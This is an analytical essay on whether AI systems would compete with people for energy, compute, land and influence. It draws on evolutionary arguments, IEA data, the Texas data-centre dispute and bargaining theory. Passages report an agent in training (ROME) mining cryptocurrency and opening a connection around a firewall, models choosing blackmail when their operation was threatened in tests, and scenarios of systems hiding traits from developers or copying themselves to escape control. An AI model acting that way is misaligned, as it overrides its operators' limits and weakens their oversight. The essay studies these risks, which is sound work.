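One argument against the idea that AI systems would want things for themselves starts from why animals do. Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a river does nothing to refill itself in a drought, while a thirsty animal will travel far to find water and a plant will push its roots deeper. Living things have to keep taking in resources, and natural selection eliminated those that did it badly, leaving survivors with drives that work as early warnings. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it. Since organisms competed for the same resources, selection also favoured those that took as much as they could and kept others away. Heylighen traces animal pecking orders and human competition for wealth, power and status to this history.

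Language models have no such history. Heylighen writes that if the electricity failed, a model would stop running and do nothing to restore the supply, which is the job of the data centre's staff. Developers keep the models that users find useful, and train them further on human approval. He therefore expects models to be submissive, and worries more about them encouraging unhealthy beliefs than about them trying to dominate people.

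This is a good reason not to assume that a system wants land because people do. But it explains only where people got the desire, and a system might acquire a similar one in another way. Heylighen's example of the power failure also fits a chatbot, which does nothing between messages, better than a system that can act on its own. A system with access to a company's servers might copy itself to another machine before the power went off, if its training had given it a reason to.

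*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025), gives a more careful version of the argument. It calls an AI system selfish if the system's own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers want. A chess program is not selfish in this sense, because its goal concerns only the game and it has no conception of itself.

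Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems may undergo natural selection in the minimal sense defined by the biologist Richard Lewontin, which requires that individuals differ, that the differences affect survival and reproduction, and that offspring inherit them. But dog breeding also meets these conditions, and many breeds are meek because breeders kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from reproducing. AI systems resemble domestic dogs because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild. Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* gives the short answer "nothing much".

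Domestication does not make a system safe. People also breed fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich note that an army could select AI systems for being lethal. Such systems would be dangerous because of what the army wanted, even if they wanted nothing for themselves.

### Whether competition between companies breeds acquisitive systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, expected competition to undermine this kind of control. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. Companies and governments would adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and would leave more and more decisions to them. Hendrycks expected those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking. Selfish systems would also be more likely to take control from people, and that loss of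 control would leave more room for selfishness. Altruism does evolve, mainly among relatives or where others return favours, but he thought these conditions were unlikely to protect people from much more capable machines. He acknowledged that worldwide coordination could prevent this outcome by limiting competition.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks defines selection to include breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. In a market, customers and regulators choose. Air travel became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and governments required it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline.

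Boudry and Friederich also consider two ways in which AI differs from aircraft. AI has a far wider range of uses, so regulators will find it hard to identify everything that might go wrong, and its designers often can't explain how a system produces its results. They argue that neither difference makes selection blind. Breeders shaped crops long before anyone knew about DNA. Some of their experiments went wrong, as when potatoes turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again, but breeders still chose which plants to keep.

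A poisonous potato makes people ill, so breeders have a good chance of finding out. Developers might take much longer to notice that an AI system uses slightly more computing power than its task requires. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the extra resources make acquisitive systems perform better, so that in each round developers make a fraction *g* more copies of them than of modest systems. Suppose also that developers catch and discard a fraction *c* of the acquisitive ones. The ratio of acquisitive to modest systems then changes in each round by a factor of

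(1 + *g*)(1 − *c*),

which is above 1 when *c* < *g*/(1 + *g*). If *g* is 0.1, developers have to catch more than about 9% of the acquisitive systems in each round to stop them from spreading. If they catch 20%, the factor is 0.88 and the trait dies out. If they catch 5%, the factor is 1.045, and a trait that starts in one system in a hundred reaches half of them after about 104 rounds.

A system that understood how developers were choosing might hide the trait, which would lower *c*. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so selection would not explain where the selfishness came from. They also see no compelling reason to expect the trait to build up over many generations without designers responding effectively. They are right about the origin, but selection can spread a trait that began elsewhere, and in the calculation it can do so from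 a starting point of one acquisitive system in a hundred.

### When people no longer control the copying

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems begin copying themselves without supervision. This would be similar to domestic animals going feral when they escape and breed without human control. The systems would compete for computing time and money, and those that got more could leave more copies. After many generations, they might be much like the people in Hobbes's natural condition, wanting resources for themselves and resisting anyone who tried to switch them off.

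Someone could also set up such a contest on purpose. Boudry and Friederich cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines an army that wants to breed the ultimate soldier. It walls off a huge park in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners use it to produce the next generation. But Boudry and Friederich doubt that very intelligent systems would leave their own development to such a process. They think such systems might plan it instead, and then blind selection would have little influence on what they wanted.

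In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think evolving AI could become dangerous long before it reached human intelligence. Germs are a good precedent, since they have no intelligence and are very hard to get rid of. Boudry himself notes in *Quillette* that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort.

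Boudry nevertheless thinks that the three overstate how close AI is to this kind of evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that where damage could be irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective precautions. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat. In the calculation above, an escape from human control would bring *c* close to zero, so even a tiny advantage *g* would be enough for acquisitive systems to spread.

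The two sides also draw different conclusions from developers' ability to copy a useful feature from one AI system into an unrelated one. Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection because it tangles the lines of descent. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to the way bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance from other lineages, without the right mutation having to arise in their own. An AI system might similarly predict what it needs to survive, then find code that provides it. Antibiotic resistance is a strong counterexample to any claim that tangled descent makes harmful traits unlikely.

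According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators first need a way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, as well as what the model can do.

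### What models learn from human writing

If selection can only spread an acquisitive trait that already exists, the trait could first come from human writing. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, by Didier Sornette and two colleagues, argues that language models learn from their training text how people deal with one another. It uses Alan Fiske's theory that people relate in four basic ways: they share things in common, defer to rank, keep things equal by taking turns, or trade at a price. Much of what people write describes ordinary cooperation, so a model is usually cooperative, and training on human approval strengthens this tendency. But people also write about unequal treaties, debt traps and sanctions, and training on approval does not remove what a model has learned from these.

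According to the paper, the harsher patterns are likely to reappear under scarcity, when one side has much more power, or when something threatens a model's continued operation. The paper describes blackmail as a combination of rank and trade. The blackmailer has power over his victim, as a superior does, and offers silence in exchange for something he wants, as a merchant might.

Heylighen also starts from models learning from human text, but he reaches a more reassuring conclusion. He argues that writers typically say what their readers find morally acceptable, so a model that predicts their words will tend to propose acceptable actions. He thinks it highly unlikely that the texts include plans to steal property or overthrow an elected government, but crime novels and histories of coups contain many such plans. He is more convincing about how models behave by default, and *Why AI Alignment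 Failure Is Structural* agrees with him on this. They disagree about how models behave under unusual conditions, such as scarcity.

Even if Sornette and his colleagues are right, a model could learn how people compete without wanting what they compete for, just as a novelist can write a convincing miser without caring much about money. The paper distinguishes between being able to represent a coercive strategy and using it, and says that dangerous behaviour doesn't require feelings or alien goals. A model that had learned to bargain ruthlessly might do so for its user or as a means to its task. To want land for itself, it would also have to acquire a self-regarding desire like the miser's. It could learn that desire from human text too, but ruthless bargaining alone wouldn't show that it had.

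### Goals that need computing power

An AI system could compete with people for resources even if it had no human-like desires. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) examines how humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. One possibility is that the systems' goals would give them no reason to destroy us. The three philosophers doubt that we can count on this, partly because most goals take scarce resources to pursue. AI systems "do not run on magic; they run on compute", and computing power uses large amounts of physical resources.

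An AI system might be interested only in obscure mathematical questions, which it could study without dealing with people. Mathematicians and AI systems could both have every theorem, but using processors and electricity to find theorems leaves less for others. The system could therefore compete with people for these resources even if it didn't care about anything people own for its own sake.

A system that had copied human desires might want a house by the sea or a higher rank than its neighbour. If such desires were the source of conflict, engineers could reduce the competition by giving the system desires less like human ones. Cappelen and colleagues' argument implies that this would not help much, because the system would need electricity to pursue those desires too. But a system with these other desires would have no use for the rank, and would want the house only if it needed the land.

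Their argument also leaves open how much a system would want. They say that more capable organisms generally use more resources, but organisms evolved by competing for resources, and AI systems need not have done so. Suppose a system has to solve a problem, and each unit of computing power halves the remaining chance of failure. The *n*th unit then raises the chance of success by (1/2)*ⁿ*. A system that cares only about success always gains a little from another unit, so it never has enough. Now suppose it also subtracts 0.01 for each unit it uses, because somebody else could have used that unit. The sixth unit adds about 0.016 to the chance of success and the seventh about 0.008, so the system stops at six, with a 98% chance of solving the problem. A desire for something as a means can therefore be modest or endless, depending on whether the system gives any weight to what others lose.

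Cappelen and colleagues expect some conflict even without a shortage. People plan to control AI systems, and a system may resist because control would interfere with its goal. Companies also want AI workers that will help them beat other companies. Those workers would seek resources because they were instructed to, so the conflicting interests would belong to the companies. Even if some systems ignored people and left the Earth, developers would return to building ones they could use. None of this establishes that humanity would be destroyed.

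Boudry and Friederich's evolutionary argument does not answer the claim that systems with many different goals would seek resources and self-preservation. They explicitly set that claim aside, though Boudry writes in Quillette that it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related.

Heylighen discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a system that has to make as many paperclips as possible and ends up turning everything, including people, into paperclips. People who fear such a system expect it to remove any obstacle to its goal. Heylighen objects that no system could list every obstacle, since the list would include rust, termites, tree roots, nesting birds and meteorites. Replacing wood with metal to avoid termites would bring more rust. An intelligent system therefore has to limit itself to steps that seem plausible, and a language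 model learns from human text which steps those are. He thinks there is zero probability that such a model would suggest human flesh as a raw material.

This objection is reasonable for a system that tries to remove every obstacle, but much weaker for one that tries to get a few more processors, which doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to recognize that more processors would help. Programmers often write about getting more computing power, so even by Heylighen's standard, a language model would treat doing so as a plausible step.

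### Evidence from training runs and tests

An observer can't tell why an AI system took a resource just by seeing it do so, but could learn more by changing the system's circumstances. A system that wants processors as a means should lose interest when its task ends, while one that wants them for itself should go on wanting them and object if another system gets them instead. If agents in a simulated society gather food because their instructions say so, their behavior shows only that they follow instructions.

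A model's statements about what it wants are weaker evidence, because a model that has learned to write like a person may answer as a person would. Heylighen makes a similar argument about feelings: when a model writes that something makes it anxious, nothing has changed inside it, and the only trace is in the text of that conversation.

In one case, an AI agent took computing power without being told to. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a model that can use tools and run code, on the cloud servers of the Chinese company Alibaba. ROME's developers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make successful behaviour more likely. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and patterns consistent with cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital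 money.

The team at first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, and the team found from the training records that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted graphics processors, the chips used for training, to mining. In one episode, it also opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address, which allowed someone outside to reach the server even though the firewall blocked incoming traffic.

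No prompt called for the mining or the connection, and the tasks required neither. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training. This suggests that the agent took the processors as a means to something else, but it is unclear what that was if the task didn't need the mining. The episodes also don't show that the agent wanted the money for itself. It may have been trying out actions during training, or reproducing something from the code it had learned from, without wanting anything. It would help to know who received the coins, and whether the agent would have kept mining if this had made it do worse at its task. The developers lost computing power whether or not the agent wanted anything, so a system can take a scarce good from people without wanting it.

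Tests that threaten a model's continued operation come closer to Hobbes's concern with self-preservation. According to *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic put models in simulated situations where they faced conflicting goals or a threat to their operation. Many leading models resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage or other harmful strategies, even when they acknowledged the ethical rules against them. A model with a goal has to keep running to achieve it, so it may have been protecting itself as a means to that goal. The same behavior in a model with no goal to protect would be better evidence that it wanted to continue for its own sake. Some researchers also caution against reading too much into tests designed to put models under pressure.

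## Energy, compute, land and influence: how scarce each is

An AI system that wanted things for itself would compete with people only over goods too scarce to satisfy both. Energy, computing power, land and influence are the usual candidates, and people can make more of some much more easily than others.

Most of the current evidence comes from data centres, the buildings full of servers that run AI systems and much of the internet. They need electricity, chips and sites because people and firms want the services they provide, so the disputes below are between people and firms, such as a family with an electricity bill and a company with a building plan. The disputes show how these goods are contested, but they are not evidence of what an AI system would want.

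### Energy

Electricity used by one customer is unavailable to others. It is expensive to store, so a grid has to produce roughly what its customers use each second. A country can have plenty of electricity over the year and still run short on a hot evening.

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, 1.5% of the world's total, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates reported in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the figure for 2025 at 485 TWh, up 17% in one year, and projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world demand. A year earlier, the IEA's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres* projected 945 TWh, slightly more than Japan uses. The agency's latest outlook, from November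 2026, rounds the 2030 projection up to 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

Supply is growing too. World consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects it to reach 30,700 TWh in 2027, according to *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that renewable output alone will rise by about 1,000 TWh a year until 2030, with over 600 TWh of that from solar panels. If data centres' consumption grows from 485 to 950 TWh in five years, it will rise by an average of 93 TWh a year. The new renewable output could cover that increase about ten times over if nobody else used it.

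Data centres compete for electricity with many other users, including people who charge electric cars or run air conditioners. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* reports the agency's projections that, over the next decade, electricity use will more than triple in transport and rise by about 35% in buildings and about a quarter in industry. Part of the growth comes from air conditioners, since cooling is overtaking heating as a use of energy in buildings.

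The shortage is also much worse in some places than world totals suggest. According to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026), data centres will account for about half of the growth in US demand this decade, and queues to connect to congested grids are the longest on record. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than the grid can supply at its peak. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could together require 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. The IEA does not expect developers to build everything they have planned.

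In the short run, the scarce good is often a grid connection rather than energy itself, because new power stations don't help a customer until there are wires to carry the electricity. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that a renewable plant takes between one and five years to build, about as long as a very large data centre, while transmission lines can take three to five times longer.

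A developer who can't get a grid connection may generate electricity on site, usually by burning natural gas. The IEA calculates that such a plant has to be 30% to 70% larger than the demand it serves, because it has no grid as backup. It expects 15 to 27 GW of these plants by 2030, mostly in the United States. But orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and turbines are now in short supply, so developers have to wait for those too.

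### Who pays for the wires

A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for any expansion. Suppose a small grid costs $100 million a year to run, excluding fuel, and its customers use a billion kilowatt-hours a year, so they pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. A new data centre then uses another 250 million kilowatt-hours a year.

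| Situation | Yearly cost | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the data centre** | $100 million | 10 cents |
| **The grid has spare capacity** | $100 million | 8 cents |
| **The grid needs new works, and everyone shares the cost** | $150 million | 12 cents |
| **The grid needs new works, and the data centre pays for them** | $150 million | 8 cents |

In the last case, the data centre pays 28 cents, which is the common rate plus 20 cents for the works. When the grid has spare capacity, the households gain from the data centre even though both use the same rival good. Their interests conflict only when the grid is full and the households have to pay part of the cost of expanding it.

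The IEA's analysis, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, "does not yet show a clear relationship" between growth in data centres and rises in electricity prices. This is an average over many electricity systems, so bills may still have risen in some of them. The IEA warns that data centres are built quickly, often request a larger connection than they need at first, and fill with servers unpredictably. A utility could therefore build too little and push up prices, or build too much and leave other customers to pay for it.

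AI may also save energy. In the same analysis, the IEA estimates that known uses of AI, such as better control of industrial processes, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035 (about 3,600 TWh), or 3% of the energy that final users consume. That would be several times what data centres are likely to use in 2030. However, these savings depend on businesses overcoming barriers to adoption, while the growth in data centres is already happening. The agency also expects faster economic growth from AI to raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035.

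### Computing power

A processor is also rival, meaning that one party's use leaves less for others, and an hour of its time is lost if nobody uses it. Programs are not rival, so once somebody finds a faster method for a calculation, everyone can do more with the processors they have.

The world's stock of servers with specialised AI chips has grown 18-fold since 2020, according to Asianet Newsable, but supply still falls short of demand. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit, is another bottleneck. New chip factories take years to build, so buyers mostly compete for the output of existing ones.

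The main buyers of chips are a handful of technology companies. Their capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to grow by another 75% in 2026. Together, five of them now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. A university that wants to train its own model has to compete with them for chips, and may get none if they outbid it.

Energy consumption by AI data centres rose by 50% in 2025, even though the energy that AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Simple tasks take little energy. The IEA calculates that if an AI system answered every ordinary internet search in the world with a simple text reply, this would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But people also turn to more demanding tasks. Generating video, reasoning at length or letting a system carry out a project on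 its own can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple reply. If efficiency improves tenfold and a user moves to tasks that need a thousand times more energy, each task takes a hundred times as much as before.

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons observed something similar about steam engines. As engines burned less coal for the same work, people found so many more uses for them that Britain burned more coal in total. This need not happen with every good. People whose light bulbs use a tenth of the electricity do not usually light their homes ten times as brightly. Nobody has yet found the point at which users have enough computing power, and that point may be further off for an AI system that can find its own work than for a person who has to read the answers.

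### Land, and the Texas pause

People cannot add much to the supply of land, but they seldom quarrel over the total. If solar farms produce an average of 10 watts for each square metre of land they cover, which is realistic in a sunny place, supplying 950 TWh a year would take about 10,800 square kilometres. That is roughly the size of Jamaica and less than 0.01% of the world's land. The data centres themselves would need far less land.

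Data centre developers compete for sites with a grid connection, water for cooling, and neighbours and officials who will tolerate the project. They have some choice of location, because sending data over long distances costs little, so a server in a desert can serve people in a city. A family that wants to live near its relatives and work has less choice, because a plot of the same size a thousand kilometres away would not meet its needs.

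Texas has had the largest recent dispute over sites and connections. According to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, developers had asked by August 2026 to connect more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres. Together the projects would need 474 GW from a grid whose record demand was a little over 90 GW. In June, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's regulators to make data centres pay for the electric infrastructure they need, so that households would not. On 3 August he ordered an audit of every data centre seeking connection, Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. The same day, the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), stopped work on its first joint study of large new users. It also stopped approving new data centres of 75 MW or more for connection.

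In September, Abbott extended the dispute to other goods. He ordered the state's water agency to enforce rules on reporting water use and its environmental agency to halt permits for data centres, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*. The environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but these are of limited use without a grid connection. As of 28 November, there was no known public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause, according to The National Law Review.

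The 474 GW figure exaggerates the scarcity, because requesting a connection commits a developer to much less than building does. The chairman of the state's utility commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in its top tier and 158 totalling 127.9 GW in a second tier, and excluded 373 totalling 302.2 GW from the study. The top tier alone would add demand equal to more than two thirds of the record peak, so the shortage is real, though much smaller than it appears from the queue. Regulators have since proposed a standard contract that would require large users to make nonrefundable payments towards new transmission equipment and pay for a minimum amount of electricity, which would give developers who only wanted to keep their options open a reason to drop out.

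Many people who oppose data centres don't want the site for themselves. News Anyway's *Texas Data Center Backlash Is Deserved, Governor Abbott Says* (2026) reports that in a March 2026 Gallup survey of 1,000 American adults, seven in ten opposed an AI data centre in their area, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed. A neighbour who objects to the noise has interests that conflict with the developer's, but the two are not competing for the land. If the neighbour's well draws on the same aquifer as the cooling system, they are also competing for water.

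So far, the parties in Texas have used audits, permits, contracts and elections. Information is also contested. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), 95% of the projects had answered the audit's questions by early December, but of the more than 400 that ERCOT asked, only six were willing to make their answers public. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office. Developers' access to the grid thus depends partly on who holds the governorship, and the number of governorships can't increase to meet demand.

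### Influence

Influence over a shared decision is a positional good. On a board of five members with one vote each, every member has a fifth of the votes. Giving each member ten votes doesn't change that share. Adding two members with equal votes reduces it to a seventh, so the original five lose influence however well the newcomers behave.

*Social Limits to Growth* (1976), by the economist Fred Hirsch, is about goods of this sort. It divides the economy into a material part, where output can keep rising, and a positional part, where it can't. In Hirsch's best-known illustration, one person in a crowd at a parade sees better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does so, nobody sees better. His definition of positional goods is broader than the one used here and includes senior jobs and quiet houses in the country, which lose their quiet as more people move there. He argued that growth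 makes competition for such goods harsher, because people who have met their material needs spend more of their income on getting ahead of others.

Political office is the clearest case of scarce influence, because only one person can serve a given term as governor. The scarcity of command is less obvious because armies and companies can grow, but doubling every general's soldiers makes none of them stronger relative to the others. Influence over opinion depends on people's attention, which is limited to 24 hours a day per person. An AI system could write a million articles in an afternoon, but people would have no more time to read them.

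Politicians, companies, voters and campaigners already compete for influence, and most of them want it partly as a means to other things. As Texas shows, a developer with enough money can outbid others for turbines and chips, but a governor can still stop the project with a letter. Any party that wants scarce goods therefore has a reason to want a say in how they are distributed, even if it does not care about rank. An AI system that sought electricity only to finish its task could have the same reason. Influence is also hard to bargain over, partly because gaining it helps a party win later disputes.

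Not all influence is zero-sum. People can all gain control over their own affairs at once, as they do when a government stops telling them what to read or where to live. A doctor who persuades a patient to take a medicine has influenced him to his benefit. People can also split up a shared decision, so that two towns that quarrel over a common school board each run their own schools. None of this creates more influence over decisions that people have to make together, such as those about war, taxes or the rules for the electricity grid. If AI systems wanted a large share of that influence, they could get it only by reducing people's share, however fast the economy grew.

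### Hume on moderate scarcity

If energy, chips and usable sites became plentiful, people and AI systems might have little left to compete for except influence. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined that nature gave everyone as much as they could want of every external good, without any effort. Nobody would then have invented property, he argued, because anyone who had something taken could easily get another just as good. People already treat air this way, and nobody wrongs others by breathing as much of it as they want.

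Hume then imagined the opposite, extreme scarcity. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever will keep them afloat, no matter who owns it. He thought that property rules also give way to self-preservation in a famine or a siege. These rules are therefore useful only between the two extremes, where there is too little to satisfy everyone but enough that people can live by the rules. The philosopher John Rawls later called this condition moderate scarcity.

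A simple example gives the limits. Suppose ten people each need one unit of food to survive and would eat three if they could.

- With 30 units or more, everyone can eat as much as they like, and it doesn't matter who owns the food.
- With between 10 and 30 units, some people will want more than they get, but there are rules under which everyone survives.
- With fewer than 10 units, somebody will starve under any rule, and that person has little reason to obey it.

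Hobbes's argument works differently in each range. With 30 units, there is no competition for food. With 20, people compete and have an interest in a rule that divides the food, though in Hobbes's natural condition they could not count on each other to keep it. With 8, someone could have good reason to fight even if everyone were trustworthy. Electricity, chips and sites are now in the middle range for most people in rich countries. That may help explain why the dispute in Texas has gone through regulators and elections, although the state's courts and police would give people a reason to keep the peace in any case.

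Scarcity is only one of Hume's conditions for property to be useful. He thought people would have no use for property, even if goods were scarce, if each cared as much about everyone else's interests as about his own. The earlier calculation about two agents sharing ten units gave the same result when each had a weight of 1.

One may object that justice covers more than property. People who had every material good could still break promises, insult each other or deny each other a vote. Hume could reply that by justice he chiefly meant the rules about possessions, but he would then be conceding the objection as it applies to votes and offices. The abundance he imagines consists of external goods, and nature could not supply votes and offices in unlimited amounts.

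A second difficulty comes from Hume himself, who wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that the desire to acquire goods for ourselves and our friends is "insatiable, perpetual, universal, and directly destructive of society". If he was right, no actual supply could be the abundance he describes in the *Enquiry*, because people would want more as soon as they had it. The two passages are consistent only if the abundance in the *Enquiry* is a thought experiment and not something growth could bring about.

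### Wants that stop and wants that grow

The economist John Maynard Keynes was more hopeful in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*. He divided human needs into those people feel whatever others have and those they feel only because meeting them would put them above others. He thought people might satisfy the first kind within about a century, but that the second may be insatiable. For example, a thirsty person stops wanting water after a few glasses, but someone who wants the largest house in the street may have to build again when a neighbour does.

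Suppose a human population and a group of AI systems share a supply of 20 terawatts (TW), about the world's current rate of total energy use. The table shows how far their combined wants exceed the supply as it grows.

| What each side wants | Supply of 20 TW | Supply of 40 TW | Supply of 173,000 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12 TW** | 4 TW short | Nothing short | Nothing short |
| **60% of whatever there is** | 4 TW short | 8 TW short | 34,600 TW short |
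| **More than the other side has** | One side loses | One side loses | One side loses |

Suppose humans and AI share a power supply of 20 TW that grows 3% a year. If each side wants a fixed 12 TW, the shortage ends in a little over six years. If each instead wants 60% of the total, the shortage never ends and grows with the supply. Both sides start by asking for 12 TW in either case, so an observer could not tell from those requests alone which kind of want they had.

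Abundance might still make the second case less bitter, since people who have plenty may mind less about losing some of it. This depends on how quickly the value of an extra unit declines as they have more. Suppose each side values its energy at the logarithm of the amount, as in the earlier examples about concern for others. Moving from 50% to 60% of the supply then adds ln 1.2, or about 0.18, whether the supply is 20 TW or a million TW. Each unit is worth less when the supply is larger, but a tenth of the supply contains proportionally more units, so the two effects cancel exactly.

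The result is very different for the system described earlier that only wants to solve a problem, and whose chance of failure halves with each unit of computing power. If there are two units in all, increasing its share from 50% to 60% raises its chance of success by about six percentage points. If there are a hundred, the same increase adds less than a trillionth. When computing power is abundant, this system has almost no reason to want a larger share, unless it gets more problems to solve. Many individual uses of AI today are like this, but people keep thinking of new ones.

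It is hard to say which kind of want an AI system would have. If it copied human desires, it would probably have both kinds. It would also lack some of the limits on human wants. A person can eat only so much and has one body to house, whereas an AI system could copy itself and use any number of processors at once. Human demand for electricity has no obvious ceiling either, because people keep inventing uses for it, but the number of people grows slowly compared with the number of servers.

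### How long growth could last

Sunlight reaches the Earth at a rate of about 173,000 TW, or 8,650 times the 20 TW that people use. If use grows by a fraction *g* each year, it equals that amount after

ln(173,000/20) / ln(1 + *g*)

years. With growth of 3% a year, this comes to about 307 years, and with 10% to about 95. World electricity use grew by 3% in 2025, although total energy use has been growing only about half as fast as electricity since 2019. At 1.5% a year the answer is about 609 years.

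Nobody could use all of this light, since clouds and ice reflect much of it and most of the rest falls on the sea. The solar farms described above produce 10 watts per square metre, so supplying 20 TW would take about 2 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mexico. At 3% growth, the farms would cover all the land on Earth after about 146 years. Long before then, disputes over energy would also be disputes over land. Fusion reactors could supply more, but using energy at 173,000 TW would release as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun.

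A hundred times more energy would postpone the limit by 156 years if energy use grew 3% a year, and by only 48 years at 10%. Even at 3%, energy use would reach the entire output of the Sun, about two billion times the part that reaches the Earth, after about 1,035 years.

Data centres' electricity consumption has recently grown faster than any of these rates. If it kept rising by 17% a year, as it did in 2025, then in about 26 years data centres would use as much electricity as the whole world used in 2025. This is very unlikely, because shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections would slow the growth first. The IEA's projection for 2030 already implies a lower rate of about 14% a year.

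For the next few decades, how much energy people and AI systems can have depends on how fast power stations and transmission lines are built, and it is physically possible for both to have several times what people use today. Over centuries, whether there is enough for both depends on whether their wants stop growing. That distant limit could matter sooner to a system that cared as much about the year 2300 as about next year. It might regard the world's deserts as already scarce and try to secure them while they were cheap.

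## Why rivals usually bargain, and when bargaining fails

Two parties can want the same scarce good without fighting over it, as households and data centre developers in Texas do. Even states, which have no authority above them, settle most of their disputes without war. Political scientists have tried to explain why rivals sometimes fight, and their explanations may also apply to conflict between people and AI systems.

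### Why a deal is nearly always possible

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting a war. They would avoid those losses if they agreed at the outset on a result like the one they expect from fighting. He imagines two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each on average, and any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both.

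Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, measures the cost of fighting as a share of the good itself. Suppose A and B both want a good worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the fight destroys a share *d* of the good, and the winner takes the rest. The reasoning then has four steps:

1. A expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, so it will accept any share at least that large.
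2. B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so it will accept any division that leaves it at least that much.
3. The two minimums add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the whole good.
4. The remaining *d* is available to share out, and however they divide it, neither does worse than by fighting.

If the two are evenly matched (*p* = 0.5) and a fight destroys a fifth of the good (*d* = 0.2), each needs a share of at least 0.4 to accept a deal. A's share can therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. In general, this bargaining range runs from *p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies this model to AI. The preprint gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), a misprint that would make it 0.4 in this example and leave only one possible deal.

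| A's chance of winning | Share that fighting destroys | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Possible shares for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| **0.5** | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

The range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as the damage fighting would do, so a less destructive war leaves less room for a deal. The deal need not be fair, because a party that would probably win can insist on most of the disputed good.

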